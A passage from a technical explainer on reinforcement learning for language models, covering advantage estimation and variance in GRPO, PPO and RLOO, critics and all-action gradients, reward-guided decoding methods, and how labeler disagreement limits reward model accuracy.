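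The division is a bigger change because the divisor differs from prompt to prompt. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of about 2.6, and a correct answer in an evenly split group gets 1. Lambert notes that the division favors prompts that the policy almost always or almost never gets right, but also that the rare success on a hard prompt may be what the policy should learn from. With learned rewards, the division also gives two responses that score 2.50 and 2.51 practically the same advantages as two that score 0 and 10, even though a gap of 0.01 means that the reward model rates the first two almost equally.

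PPO and GRPO also limit how far an update can move the policy, by ignoring further changes to a token's probability once it has moved too far in the favored direction. This limit has no effect on the first update from a fresh batch, because the policy is still the one that generated the rollouts. For that update, both methods are ordinary policy-gradient estimators that differ in how they compute advantages.

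### What a critic can add, and what it can spoil

All of the noise in the last column of the first table comes from the second token. Rollouts that start with B always give −0.75, while those that start with A give +3.75 or −1.25, depending on the second token. A perfect critic could remove this noise. If we replace the final reward with the critic's value after the first token, A has an advantage of 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 and B has an advantage of 4 − 2.5 = +1.5, so every rollout gives −0.75.

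However, the critic's errors now bias the gradient. A critic that was never trained on AB might value the prefix A at 0. The average estimate would then be −1 instead of −0.75, and more rollouts wouldn't correct it. If the critic is only a baseline for the real final reward, such an error adds noise but no bias.

PPO implementations usually choose a point between these extremes with a parameter $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the final reward counts in full at every token, and at $\lambda=0$ each token's advantage depends only on the critic's next prediction (except at the last token, where the reward arrives). In between, the final reward's weight is multiplied by $\lambda$ for each token back from the end. With $\lambda=0.95$, less than 0.01% of it reaches a token 200 positions before the end. Venkatraman and colleagues instead tried $\lambda=0.999888$, which leaves about 40% after 8,192 tokens.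 This gave clearly higher rewards than $\lambda=1$ on a set of reasoning puzzles, apparently because the reduction in noise outweighed the small added bias.

The main experiments kept $\lambda=1$, so a critic could help only by reducing noise. With 4-billion-parameter policies, an ordinary critic beat the group mean on the reasoning puzzles, did slightly worse at predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and did much worse on Sudoku, where judging a half-filled grid more or less requires solving it. Showing the critic the solved grid, which the condition on baselines allows, produced the largest improvement of any task. The comparison with the group mean matched the number of rollouts but not the total computation, so it doesn't settle whether a critic is worth the computation it uses.

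Estimating the baseline from the policy itself takes less compute. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) predicts the baseline with a linear regression on the policy's hidden states and its uncertainty about the tokens it wrote. A baseline computed from a response's own hidden states would depend on that response, so the method samples two responses per prompt and uses each one to predict the other's baseline.

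### Tied groups and missing responses

When all the responses in a GRPO group receive the same score, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *BV-Blend* (2026) includes a proof, which still holds when an implementation adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The advantages are also zero in RLOO, because the mean of the other scores equals each response's own score. In both cases, the reward contributes nothing to the update, however good or bad the responses were.

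The KL penalty can still change the model when the advantages are zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 math problems that a model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantages vanished, and the penalty dominated the updates.

With right-or-wrong rewards, ties are common. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ is tied with probability

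$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

In a group of eight responses, each with probability $p$ of being correct, the chance of a tie (all right or all wrong) is under 1% at $p=0.5$, but 43% at $p=0.9$ and 66% at $p=0.05$. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) found that before any training, Qwen3-1.7B got either none or all of its eight attempts right on 51.4% of 37,970 math prompts. Groups scored by a learned reward model rarely tie, but dividing by the standard deviation can turn trivial differences in their scores into full-sized advantages.

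Groups in which every response gets the same reward waste computation, but they don't bias the gradient in RLOO. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight responses give no reward gradient, but the expected gradient over all groups is still correct. If the probability $p$ of solving the prompt is exactly 0 or 1, the true gradient is also zero, so the only loss is the computation spent on the rollouts.

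Even when scores differ, a group of sampled responses can miss the best one. In the two-token example, the best response, AB, has a probability of 0.05, so a group of eight misses it with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. A 95% chance of sampling it at least once requires 59 rollouts. For a response with a probability of one in a thousand, it requires about 3,000.

With the baseline of 2.5, the estimate for A's first-token logit averages −0.99 in groups without AB and −0.28 in groups with at least one AB. Groups without AB are twice as common, so the overall average is −0.75. But each update uses only one group from this prompt, and most updates push A down harder than they should. If A's probability fell to 0.25 before the policy learned to follow it with B, AB would be missing from 82% of groups.

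The policy does learn something about tokens it hasn't sampled, because lowering the probability of one token raises the others. A rollout of AA scores below average, so the update makes a second A less likely and B more likely, but only because B is the sole alternative. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the same update raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, regardless of which tokens would have earned a high reward. Even in the two-token example, three-quarters of the expected push toward B after A comes from the rare rollouts of AB.

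### How fast more rollouts reduce the noise

Averaging $N$ independent rollouts divides the variance by $N$ and the standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$. In the two-token example, averaging eight rollouts reduces the standard deviation from 1.06 to 0.375, which is still half the size of the gradient. Reducing it to a tenth of the gradient takes 200 rollouts.

GRPO's rollouts are not quite independent, because they share a mean and a standard deviation. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the variance for each prompt still shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rollouts, as long as no single rollout can change the estimate too much.

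Measurements on large models fit the square-root rule over a wide range. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and varied the number of responses per update from 512 to 32,768. A measured gradient is the true gradient plus noise, and averaging over more responses shrinks only the noise. Up to 8,192 responses, the length of the measured gradient fell as the batch size to the power −0.47, close to the −0.5 expected for pure noise. The measured gradient was therefore probably mostly noise, even with thousands of responses per update. Training still works because the noise points in a different direction each time and largely cancels over many updates.

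The gradient's length declined more slowly for larger batches. Going from 16,384 to 32,768 responses multiplied it by 0.82, while the square-root rule predicts 0.71. Runs with batches this large also needed 1.6 times as many responses to reach the same accuracy. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern for PPO, with an exponent of −0.47 up to 2,048 responses and a slower decline after that. The gradient's length is an indirect measure of noise, but the results for the two algorithms are close.

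Extra rollouts can go to new prompts or to prompts already in the batch, and the noise depends on which. With $N$ rollouts in total and $m$ per prompt, Choi and colleagues prove that

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{1}{N}\Sigma_w+\frac{m}{N}\Sigma_b$$

where $\Sigma_w$ measures how much gradients differ between responses to the same prompt and $\Sigma_b$ how much the average gradient differs between prompts. For a fixed $N$, one rollout per prompt is best, as long as a good baseline is available from elsewhere. They checked this on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, with baselines computed in advance from separate rollouts. Eight rollouts per prompt gave noisier gradients than one, especially when the prompts came from several domains.

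Li and colleagues, by contrast, found similar gradient lengths for groups of 8 and 16 when the total number of responses stayed the same. The results are compatible because Li and colleagues used only math problems, for which $\Sigma_b$ is probably smaller, and compared 8 with 16 rather than with 1. GRPO also gets its baseline from the group, so larger groups have the offsetting benefit of a more precise baseline, though the benefit is modest. For a prompt that the policy solves half of the time, Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that doubling the group from 8 to 16 lowers the baseline's standard error from 0.19 to 0.13.

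If the number of prompts is fixed instead, larger groups mean more rollouts, and they help. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that among groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32, the largest gave 7-billion-parameter models the lowest test loss. When computation was fixed, small groups did better at low budgets and large ones at high budgets.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SALT*, are more skeptical about adding rollouts. They raised the group size from 2 to 256 and tracked an "effective sample size", the squared length of the summed gradients divided by the sum of their squared lengths. It leveled off as the group grew, which they attribute to redundancy. Rollouts for one prompt produce similar gradients, and GRPO's subtraction of the mean cancels what they share. But independent gradients that are mostly noise also have an effective sample size near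 1 by this formula, so a low value is compatible with the square-root rule.

### Length and vocabulary size

A longer response adds more noisy terms to the gradient estimate. If the terms are uncorrelated, the variance grows in proportion to length. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by generating 128 answers to one math question with Qwen2.5-7B and measuring how far each answer's gradient lay from the average. In the part of the last layer examined, the squared distance rose roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

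Jang (2026) points out in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* that the variance of a sum of $T$ terms also includes $T(T-1)/2$ covariances, so it can grow with the square of the response length if the terms are positively correlated. The terms $\nabla\log\pi(y_t)$ are uncorrelated across positions, because each averages zero whatever the earlier text was. Correlations can arise only from multiplying them all by the same reward, which may be why He and colleagues saw linear rather than quadratic growth.

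Algorithms adjust for response length in different ways. GRPO divides each response's gradient by that response's length, a variant called DAPO divides by the total length of all responses in the batch, and Dr. GRPO divides by a constant. According to He and colleagues, GRPO and DAPO shrink the updates as responses get longer, while DAPO and Dr. GRPO have more noise relative to the size of the gradient. They propose weighting responses in inverse proportion to length and then rescaling, which they describe as unbiased. Their proof treats lengths as fixed in advance, but a response's length depends on the tokens drawn, so the claim holds only approximately. On an arithmetic puzzle, DAPO with this weighting reached in 375 steps the accuracy that DAPO alone reached in 1,000.

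Vocabulary size matters less than one might expect. At one position, the sampled term in the gradient with respect to the logits has a variance of

$$1-\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid s)^2$$

before multiplication by the advantage. This is 0.5 for two equally likely tokens and can never exceed 1, even for 128,000. Where the policy gives one token a probability of 99%, it is about 0.02. Noise therefore depends on how uncertain the policy is, not on how many tokens it could theoretically write.

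Sampling is inefficient when a good option has a low probability. If only one response earns a reward and its probability is $p$, the standard error of the push toward it falls to the size of the push itself after about $1/p$ rollouts. That is roughly 20 rollouts for a probability of 0.05 and 1,000 for a probability of 0.001. Sampling is also inefficient within a response. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that only a small fraction of token positions carry useful signal, while GRPO spreads its gradient over all of them.

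### One action or many?

We can treat a response as one action drawn from an enormous set, or as a sequence of actions, one per token. Jang said in a podcast tutorial that this choice greatly affects the noise, but later published a correction.

When the only reward comes at the end, the two views give the same estimate. Treating the response as one action multiplies $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ by $r$. Treating each token as an action multiplies each $\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ by the total reward from that token onward, which is also $r$, so the terms add up to the same product.

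With rewards for individual tokens, treating each token as an action has lower variance, contrary to what Jang originally suggested. Suppose we split the rewards in the two-token example, keeping the totals the same, so that a first B earns 4 at once and a B after A earns 10. After a first B, the second token doesn't affect the reward, so the exact gradient on its logits is zero. If we treat the whole response as one action, we still multiply the second token's term by the full reward of 4, which gives +2 or −2 for the logit of A, depending on the token drawn. These values average to zero, so they only add noise. Treating each token as an action leaves out the 4, because the policy earned it before the second token, and gives exactly 0 every time.

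A good critic has the same effect without token rewards, since its baseline of 4 after B also cancels the reward the second token didn't influence. Even with a single final score, treating the response as one action or many matters in practice because it determines whether the baseline can change partway through the response.

According to Jang, language-model developers mostly score whole responses because useful rewards for single tokens are hard to define. The KL penalty is an exception because it is a sum of separate terms, one for each token. PPO counts against each token only the penalties from its own position onward, while RLOO subtracts the total penalty for the whole response from that response's reward.

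## Can a model be trained to score all next tokens at once?

Training a model to score all next tokens at once is computationally feasible. A language model's output layer already produces one number for every token in the vocabulary in a single pass, and a network of the same shape can learn to estimate the next-token value $Q(s,v)$ instead. Scoring 128,000 candidates then takes little more computation than scoring one.

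The difficulty is that the training data covers few of the values the network produces. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the network produces 128 million values over a 1,000-token rollout, but the rollout provides evidence about only 1,000 of them, one at each position. The network extrapolates its values for the other 127,999 tokens at each position from other text.

### Summing over every token

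If $\hat Q$ is the learned estimate of the next-token value, one rollout gives the gradient estimate

$$\hat g=\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\nabla\pi(v\mid s_t)\,\hat Q(s_t,v)$$

This is the all-action gradient. It has the same inner sum over the vocabulary as the exact formula, but it uses learned values and only the prefixes the rollout visited.

Suppose $\hat Q$ is perfect in the two-token example, so it scores A at 1 and B at 4 as first tokens. Raising A's first-token logit raises A's probability at a rate of 0.25 and lowers B's at the same rate. Every rollout therefore gives the exact gradient for that logit, 0.25 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.75, whichever token the policy drew.

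The second position is different because the half of rollouts that start with B contribute nothing to the logit of B after A. After A, the exact push on that logit is 0.09 × (10 − 0) = 0.9. With a perfect baseline, the estimate from the sampled token is 0.1 nine times in ten and 8.1 otherwise. The all-action estimate is 0.9 whenever a rollout starts with A, even if no rollout has ever contained AB. Over all rollouts, the variance is 3.08 for the sampled estimate and 0.20 for the all-action estimate. All of that 0.20 comes from the choice of first token.

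Petit, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2019), in *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods*, explain this with the law of total variance. For an estimate $\hat g$ computed at a prefix $s$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)=\operatorname{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g\mid s]\big)+\mathbb{E}_s\big[\operatorname{Var}(\hat g\mid s)\big]$$

The left term of the sum is noise from the path that led to the prefix, and the right term is noise from the choice of token there. (The paper's commentary swaps these two labels.) Summing over the vocabulary removes only the noise from token choice. The path matters a great deal in a long response, because the prefix at position 500 results from 499 random draws.

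Errors in $\hat Q$ also remain. Petit and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, whose movements form a continuous range, so they averaged over up to 512 sampled actions instead of summing over all of them. On a task of balancing a pendulum, the error in the gradient fell in inverse proportion to the number of actions, then leveled off above zero. They attribute the remaining error to the critic, though by their variance formula some of it should be noise from the path. Reducing the error still helped the policy solve the task in fewer steps.

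### A critic with one output per token

*An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) used the all-action gradient to train translation models. The reward was BLEU, a score for how closely a translation's word sequences match a reference translation. At each step, a second network, the critic, took the policy's partial translation as input and produced a value for every possible next token.

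The critic learned by predicting its own later predictions. After the policy drew token $y_t$, the target for $\hat Q(s_t,y_t)$ was

$$q_t=r_t+\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid s_{t+1})\,\hat Q(s_{t+1},v)$$

where $r_t$ is the change in BLEU from adding that token. This is temporal-difference learning. It gives less noisy targets than the final score of one rollout, but it also passes errors in the critic back to earlier positions. Bahdanau and colleagues computed the targets with a slowly updated copy of the critic, and found this crucial.

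The loss compares the target only with the value of the token that the policy drew, so it doesn't correct the values of the other tokens. Those values still enter both the policy's gradient and the sum in the target. Suppose we add a worthless first token C, with a probability of 0.01, to the two-token example. The correct push on its logit is about −0.025. If the critic wrongly values C at 100, the push becomes about +1, larger than the push of 0.75 against A. The policy will then write C more and more often until enough rollouts contain it to correct the critic.

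Bahdanau and colleagues saw this happen, with very high values for tokens that the policy rarely wrote. They added a penalty to the critic's loss:

$$C_t=\sum_{v}\Big(\hat Q(s_t,v)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\sum_{u}\hat Q(s_t,u)\Big)^2$$

Here $|\mathcal V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The penalty pulls every token's value toward the average over the vocabulary. The rest of the loss can pull a value away from that average where there are rollouts, but values without rollouts tend to stay close to it. If all values at a prefix were equal, the all-action gradient there would be zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. So the penalty makes the model treat untried tokens as about average by default, but it also shrinks some real differences in value.

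Training did not converge without the penalty. Dai, Xie and Hovy (2018), in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization*, found a similar result with a related method that also sums over the whole vocabulary. At one setting, removing the penalty lowered the average BLEU from 29.26 to 26.27, even after they excluded extreme values from runs that diverged. Ordinary supervised training scored 28.1.

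Bahdanau and colleagues also tried the critic as a mere baseline for sampled rewards, which keeps the gradient unbiased. Their BLEU scores, when the model always wrote its most probable next token, were:

| Translation task | Supervised training | Critic as baseline | All-action gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, convolutional encoder | 19.33 | 22.24 | 21.66 |
| German–English, recurrent encoder | 25.82 | 27.42 | 27.27 |
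| English–French | 29.33 | 29.83 | 30.85 |

Both reinforcement learning methods in the English–French row also included some supervised training.

The all-action gradient did slightly worse on German–English, which had only about 153,000 sentence pairs. It fitted the training set faster, and Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that the other method's noisier gradients helped prevent overfitting. On English–French, with more than 12 million pairs, the all-action gradient did better by a full point. On a spelling-correction task with practically unlimited data, it made fewer errors in three of four settings and about as many in the other. These results are reasonable evidence that the method can work, but they don't show a decisive advantage over a good baseline.

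The setting was also much easier than RLHF. The critic received the reference translation as input, and BLEU can score a partial translation, so the critic got feedback at every token. Open-ended prompts have no reference answer, and a standard reward model's scores for partial responses are unreliable. Dai and colleagues, whose critic also had access to the reference, still called their learned values "far from perfect".

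### Steering a frozen model

More recent work on scoring next tokens mostly concerns guided generation, also called reward-guided decoding, in which the language model stays frozen. At each position, the software adds a multiple $w$ of a candidate's score to its log probability, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{guided}}(v\mid s)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)\,e^{\,w\,\hat Q(s,v)}$$

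With $w=10$, a candidate that scores 0.9 gains a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, over one that scores 0.4.

In reward-augmented decoding, Deng and Raffel score each candidate in a separate pass of a small reward model. They trained the reward model on comments that people had rated for toxicity, and on product and movie reviews labeled by sentiment. It learned to predict the rating of a whole text from each of its prefixes, with training giving more weight to later prefixes. The method made GPT-2 Large less toxic than any other decoding method they compared, and about matched methods that retrain the language model.

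A scorer with one output per token avoids the separate passes, but it is less flexible. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, built one by splitting the score into two parts:

$$\hat Q(s,v)=\langle h(s),\,a\rangle+\langle h(s),\,M e(v)\rangle$$

Here $h(s)$ is the scorer's hidden state for the prefix and $e(v)$ is a fixed vector that represents the token. The vector $a$ and the matrix $M$ are learned. The left part scores the prefix, and the right part estimates how much the next token will raise or lower that score.

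This design limits the scores a model can produce. The scores form a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every token. In this formula, the table's rank, the number of independent patterns from which it can build its rows, can't exceed the length of the hidden state. Troshin and colleagues give an example in which each first name should score 1 when followed by its own surname and 0 when followed by any other, so "Ramaphosa" scores 1 after "Cyril" and "Zuma" scores 1 after "Jacob". With 1,000 such names, the table has a rank of 1,000, so a scorer with 768 numbers in its hidden state can't reproduce it exactly, though it might still give the right surname the highest score. A reward model that reads each candidate as part of the text does not have this limit.

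For toxicity and sentiment, the limit didn't matter. The slower reward model's score tables had a low rank, and a one-pass scorer trained to imitate that model did about as well on toxicity and slightly better on sentiment. A one-pass scorer trained directly on the labels did slightly worse. These results may not carry over to qualities such as accuracy, because a surname is correct only after particular prefixes, while an insult is rude after most. Troshin and colleagues also note that Han and colleagues (2024) got better results from scoring candidates separately.

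Untried tokens were a problem here too. Troshin and colleagues drew a random token at each position during training and pushed its estimated effect toward zero, so that the scorer wouldn't change the language model's probabilities where there was no evidence. Bahdanau and colleagues' penalty has the same purpose. Leaving out the random-token step made the text less fluent, but training did not break down, probably because the software considered only the language model's most probable tokens and the model was frozen, so a bad score could spoil a sentence but couldn't change the policy.

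Rashid and colleagues (2025) call their one-pass scorer FaRMA, short for Faster Reward Model for Alignment. In summarizing Reddit posts, it cut generation time from 19.4 seconds to 2.99 because it needed about 53 calls per summary, compared with nearly 600 for methods that scored ten candidates separately.

A variant of guided decoding is in commercial use, though not for text. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, uses a recommender that generates each recommendation as a short sequence of codes. In *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a small network that takes the recommender's hidden states as input and scores candidate codes by the clicks or gifts they are likely to bring. They report consistent improvements on the live platform. This task is much easier than scoring prose, because the sequences are only a few codes long and users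 constantly give feedback.

### What should a prefix's score mean?

Even with fast scoring, developers must choose what the scores should predict. Methods for guided decoding have used at least three targets, and the choice of target can change which of two prefixes scores higher.

The simplest method is to copy preferences between complete responses to their beginnings, or prefixes. If a labeler preferred one response to another, Rashid and colleagues (2024) also treat the preferred response's first token as preferred to the other's first token, its first two tokens as preferred to the other's first two, and so on. They then train a Bradley-Terry model on all these pairs. They prove that, with enough data, the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that a response starting with one is preferred to a response starting with the other in the preference data.

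That probability depends on which responses happen to be in the dataset. The 2025 paper constructs an example with three comparisons. The best response beats an ordinary one, and the ordinary one beats two bad responses that begin the same way as the best one. That shared beginning therefore wins once and loses twice against the ordinary response's beginning. The model gives it a one-in-three chance of winning, so its score is lower by $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), even though it can lead to the best response. If the dataset had included only one of the bad responses, the two beginnings would have tied.

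Controlled decoding instead aims for the average reward over the reference policy's continuations:

$$V_{\text{ref}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\mid \text{the text begins with } s\big]$$

As Rashid and colleagues (2025) describe it, the method samples a continuation from the reference policy, scores the complete response with an ordinary reward model, and trains the scorer to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and that score. The score from a single continuation is noisy, but predicting the mean score minimizes the average squared error, so the best prediction for A in the two-token example is its true value of 1. Deng and Raffel also minimize a squared error, but their continuations come from labeled text, so their scorer learns an average over what people wrote.

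FaRMA's target is the reward of the best possible continuation. Its training alternates between two losses. One is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses. The other makes the score of each prefix match the highest score among its one-token extensions:

$$V(s)=\max_{v}V(sv)$$

If this holds at every position, the best complete response's reward passes all the way back to the first token.

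When a model scores all next tokens in one pass, finding the highest value is trivial, and FaRMA's training does it routinely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the common view that finding the highest value among as many as 128,000 tokens at every position is intractable, and gives this as the reason that language-model training uses methods such as PPO and GRPO. The search would be nearly intractable if every token needed a separate pass.

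The maximum may be inaccurate because it favors tokens whose values are overestimated. If all 128,000 tokens had a true value of 0 and the scorer's errors were independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score would be about 4.4 on average, while the mean score would be close to 0. Real errors are not independent, and the Bradley-Terry loss limits them for complete responses. But each prefix's target is still the maximum of other learned scores, so overestimates can spread to earlier prefixes.

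Rashid and colleagues (2025) prove that FaRMA, once trained, scores a prefix of the best response at least as high as any other prefix. The proof assumes unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, and these assumptions rule out this kind of error.

They compared the methods on 100 summaries and 50 dialogue responses. A separate reward model scored the results:

| Method | Score given to a prefix | Summary reward | Minutes for 100 | Dialogue reward | Minutes for 50 |
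|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | None | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Ordinary reward model | Not defined by training | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| Copied preferences | Chance of winning in the data | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| Controlled decoding | Average continuation | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| FaRMA | Best continuation | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| Cascade reward sampling | Ordinary reward model at ends of phrases | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
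| PPO | None after training | 2.05 | 2 | 1.92 | 2 |

FaRMA matched PPO on summaries without any change to the language model. In the paper's dialogue results, cascade reward sampling scored higher than FaRMA, 1.92 to 1.80, although the paper calls FaRMA the best guided method on that task. The standard errors are near 0.2, so the difference could easily be chance. With more time, cascade reward sampling can also reach higher rewards, up to 2.60 on summaries in 78 minutes.

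FaRMA differs from controlled decoding in its architecture and training losses as well as in its target, so we can't tell from the table whether its better results come from using the maximum instead of the average. A reward model's score is also an imperfect measure of quality. In one of the paper's sample posts, a woman complains that she always has to suggest plans with her boyfriend. FaRMA's summary includes this complaint but then contradicts it by adding that he is "more likely to reach out and suggest plans".

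### An average or a maximum?

Rashid and colleagues (2025) nonetheless have an argument against averages that doesn't depend on these results. In their example, a prefix starting with one token (R, for risky) leads equally often to a reward of 6 or −6, while a prefix starting with another (S, for safe) always leads to a reward of 4. Controlled decoding prefers S because its average is 4 rather than 0, even though the best response starts with R. Rashid and colleagues object that RLHF exists to improve the reference policy, so it makes no sense to judge prefixes by what that policy would currently do with them.

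This objection fails for a policy gradient. Suppose the policy writes R or S with equal probability, so its expected reward is 2. With the averages, the gradient for R's logit is 0.25 × (0 − 4) = −1. With the maxima, it is 0.25 × (6 − 4) = +0.5, which wrongly raises R's probability. Raising it to 0.6 lowers the expected reward to 1.6, because the policy is still no better at choosing the good continuation of R over the bad one.

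R's average will rise as the policy learns to follow R with the good continuation, and it exceeds 4 once that continuation's probability passes 5/6. But R could become too rare before then, as with A in the two-token example. Sampling more widely would address this problem, but replacing the average with a maximum would give the wrong gradient.

The objection is much stronger in guided decoding, because the average is based on what the frozen reference policy would write next, and the guided model will write something else. With $w=1$, guidance at the second position multiplies the odds of the response worth 6 by $e^{12}$, so after R the guided model would almost never write the bad continuation. But guidance with averages makes it start with R only 1.8% of the time. Guidance with maxima makes it start with R 88% of the time and raises its expected reward from 4.04 to 5.76.

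To follow the best policy under RLHF's objective, which includes a KL penalty, guided decoding has to score each prefix $s$ by $\beta\log W(s)$ rather than by the maximum reward among its continuations. Here $W(s)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's continuations. For R this value is 5.31 when $\beta=1$ and 1.70 when $\beta=10$, while for S it is 4 in both cases. R's value is close to its maximum of 6 when the penalty is light, because the policy can favor the good continuation, and it falls toward the average of 0 as the penalty grows, because the policy has to stay closer to the reference policy.

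*Q♯* (2025) describes a method well suited to this case, in which a scorer learns the whole distribution of rewards that follow each prefix under the reference policy. The method then computes the optimal value from that distribution. If the scorer has learned that R leads to 6 or −6 with equal probability, the formula gives the value for any $\beta$. The scorer learns from sampled rewards rather than its own later predictions, so it avoids the updates that can make temporal-difference learning unstable.

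Taking a maximum makes the most sense when software actually explores the continuations. In *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025) gave a language model an extra output that predicts the final reward of the text so far, with almost no additional computation. Their software writes several branches, ten tokens at a time by default, and chooses the branch that leads to the highest predicted reward. The resulting responses won 79.7% of comparisons with responses the same model wrote by choosing its most probable token each time. The predictions can still be wrong, but each one is for text the model has written, and the maximum is over a few branches instead of 128,000 untried tokens.

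### One-pass scorers in training

Most training for large language models does not use the critic that Bahdanau and colleagues used. *Performance Foundations of Parallel &amp; Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the usual critic as estimating one value for each prefix in a rollout, but none for the other tokens the policy could have written.

Two methods from 2025 avoid training a separate scorer by treating the policy's own logits as next-token values. The idea follows from the formula for the best policy's next-token probabilities, rewritten with logarithms:

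$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(v\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)}=\beta\log W(sv)-\beta\log W(s)$$

The right side is how much the token $v$ adds to the value of the prefix. In the two-token example with $\beta=2$, the best policy starts with A 68% of the time, up from 50%. The left side is $2\ln(0.68/0.5)$, or about 0.62, and on the right side, the value rises from 4.90 to 5.51. A perfectly trained policy would therefore also score every next token perfectly in one pass, up to a constant at each prefix.

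*ShiQ* (2025) turns this into a loss that makes the logits at one position consistent with those at the next. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) adds up the mismatches along a whole rollout and squares the total, so the values of the intermediate prefixes cancel. These methods learn from rollouts in a different way, but they don't provide evidence about tokens that no rollout contains. The final reward still applies only to the response the policy wrote, and the logits of other tokens change through the rescaling of probabilities and shared weights.

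A model can be trained with an exact sum over the vocabulary when the score of every token is already known. In *The Weakest Link* (2026), a small model learns to reason from a larger teacher model, and the immediate reward for a token depends on the probability the teacher gives it. One pass of the teacher provides these probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so the method can average the immediate reward over all next tokens instead of using only the sampled one. The paper proves that this lowers the variance of the gradient without adding bias. The average is exact only for the immediate reward, so a token's effect on later rewards still has to be estimated from sampled text.

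The KL penalty, with its exact sum over next tokens at each prefix, has the same structure. Amini and colleagues show that its gradient also contains a term for how the policy's parameters change the probability of reaching that prefix, and they estimate this term from sampled responses. The survey *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites their estimator as its evidence that exact averaging of this kind is "just beginning" to enter language-model training.

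Both successes rely on probabilities that a language model already computes for every token. For a learned reward, a one-pass scorer can supply the missing values with little compute. The sum over the vocabulary then has no sampling noise, but nearly all of its 128,000 values are guesses about tokens that the policy has never tried after that prefix.

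## How accurate are reward models, and does accuracy decide how well training goes?

A training method treats the reward model's score for a finished response as correct, whether it samples tokens or sums over the whole vocabulary. But that score is a prediction of what labelers would prefer, and labelers often disagree.

### How often do labelers agree?

The labelers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time (Ouyang et al., 2022). A second group, who supplied none of the data, agreed about 77% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had not learned from with about 70% accuracy. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) cites a lower agreement rate of about 63% for Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

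These rates put a ceiling on accuracy. If a share $m$ of labelers takes the majority's side on a pair, the best possible prediction is the majority's choice, which matches a randomly chosen labeler with probability $m$. Two random labelers agree with probability

$$m^2+(1-m)^2$$

If every pair were equally contested, 73% agreement would mean $m=0.84$, so a perfect reward model would match 84% of individual labels. If labelers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would match only 73%. Any other mixture of easy and contested pairs puts the ceiling on accuracy between these two figures. For an agreement rate of 63%, the ceiling is between 63% and 76%. InstructGPT's reward models may therefore have been close to their ceiling.

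Newer datasets have several people judge the same item, which shows how often they disagree. Wang and colleagues found that for 45.6% of pairs in MultiPref, at least one person preferred each response. In HelpSteer2, where people rate single responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, ratings differed by two points or more for 43.5% of responses, and 24.3% of responses received both low and high ratings. People agreed much more about safety, with fully consistent judgments of harmlessness on 87.1% of MultiPref's pairs.

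Each additional judge makes a split more likely, so the 45.6% does not mean that people agree less than they did in 2022. Four people who each side with the majority 84% of the time would split on half of all pairs. But the polarized ratings suggest that much of the disagreement comes from different standards rather than careless labeling.

### What disagreement does to the scores

When labelers disagree about a pair, Bradley-Terry training pushes the gap between the two scores toward the log odds of the split. A 60% majority gives a gap of 0.41, and a 95% majority gives 2.94. The gap therefore measures how many people prefer a response, not how much better it is. If 95% of labelers dislike a clumsy phrase but only 60% notice a dangerous error in medical advice, avoiding the clumsy phrase raises the reward about seven times as much as avoiding the error.

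With three or more responses, the fitted scores can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of labelers rank a short answer first, a detailed one second and a rambling one last. The other 40% rank the detailed answer first, the rambling one second and the short one last. If the dataset compares every pair equally often, the short answer wins 60% of its comparisons. The detailed answer wins 40% against the short one and 100% against the rambling one, an average of 70%, so it gets the higher score even though most labelers prefer the short answer.

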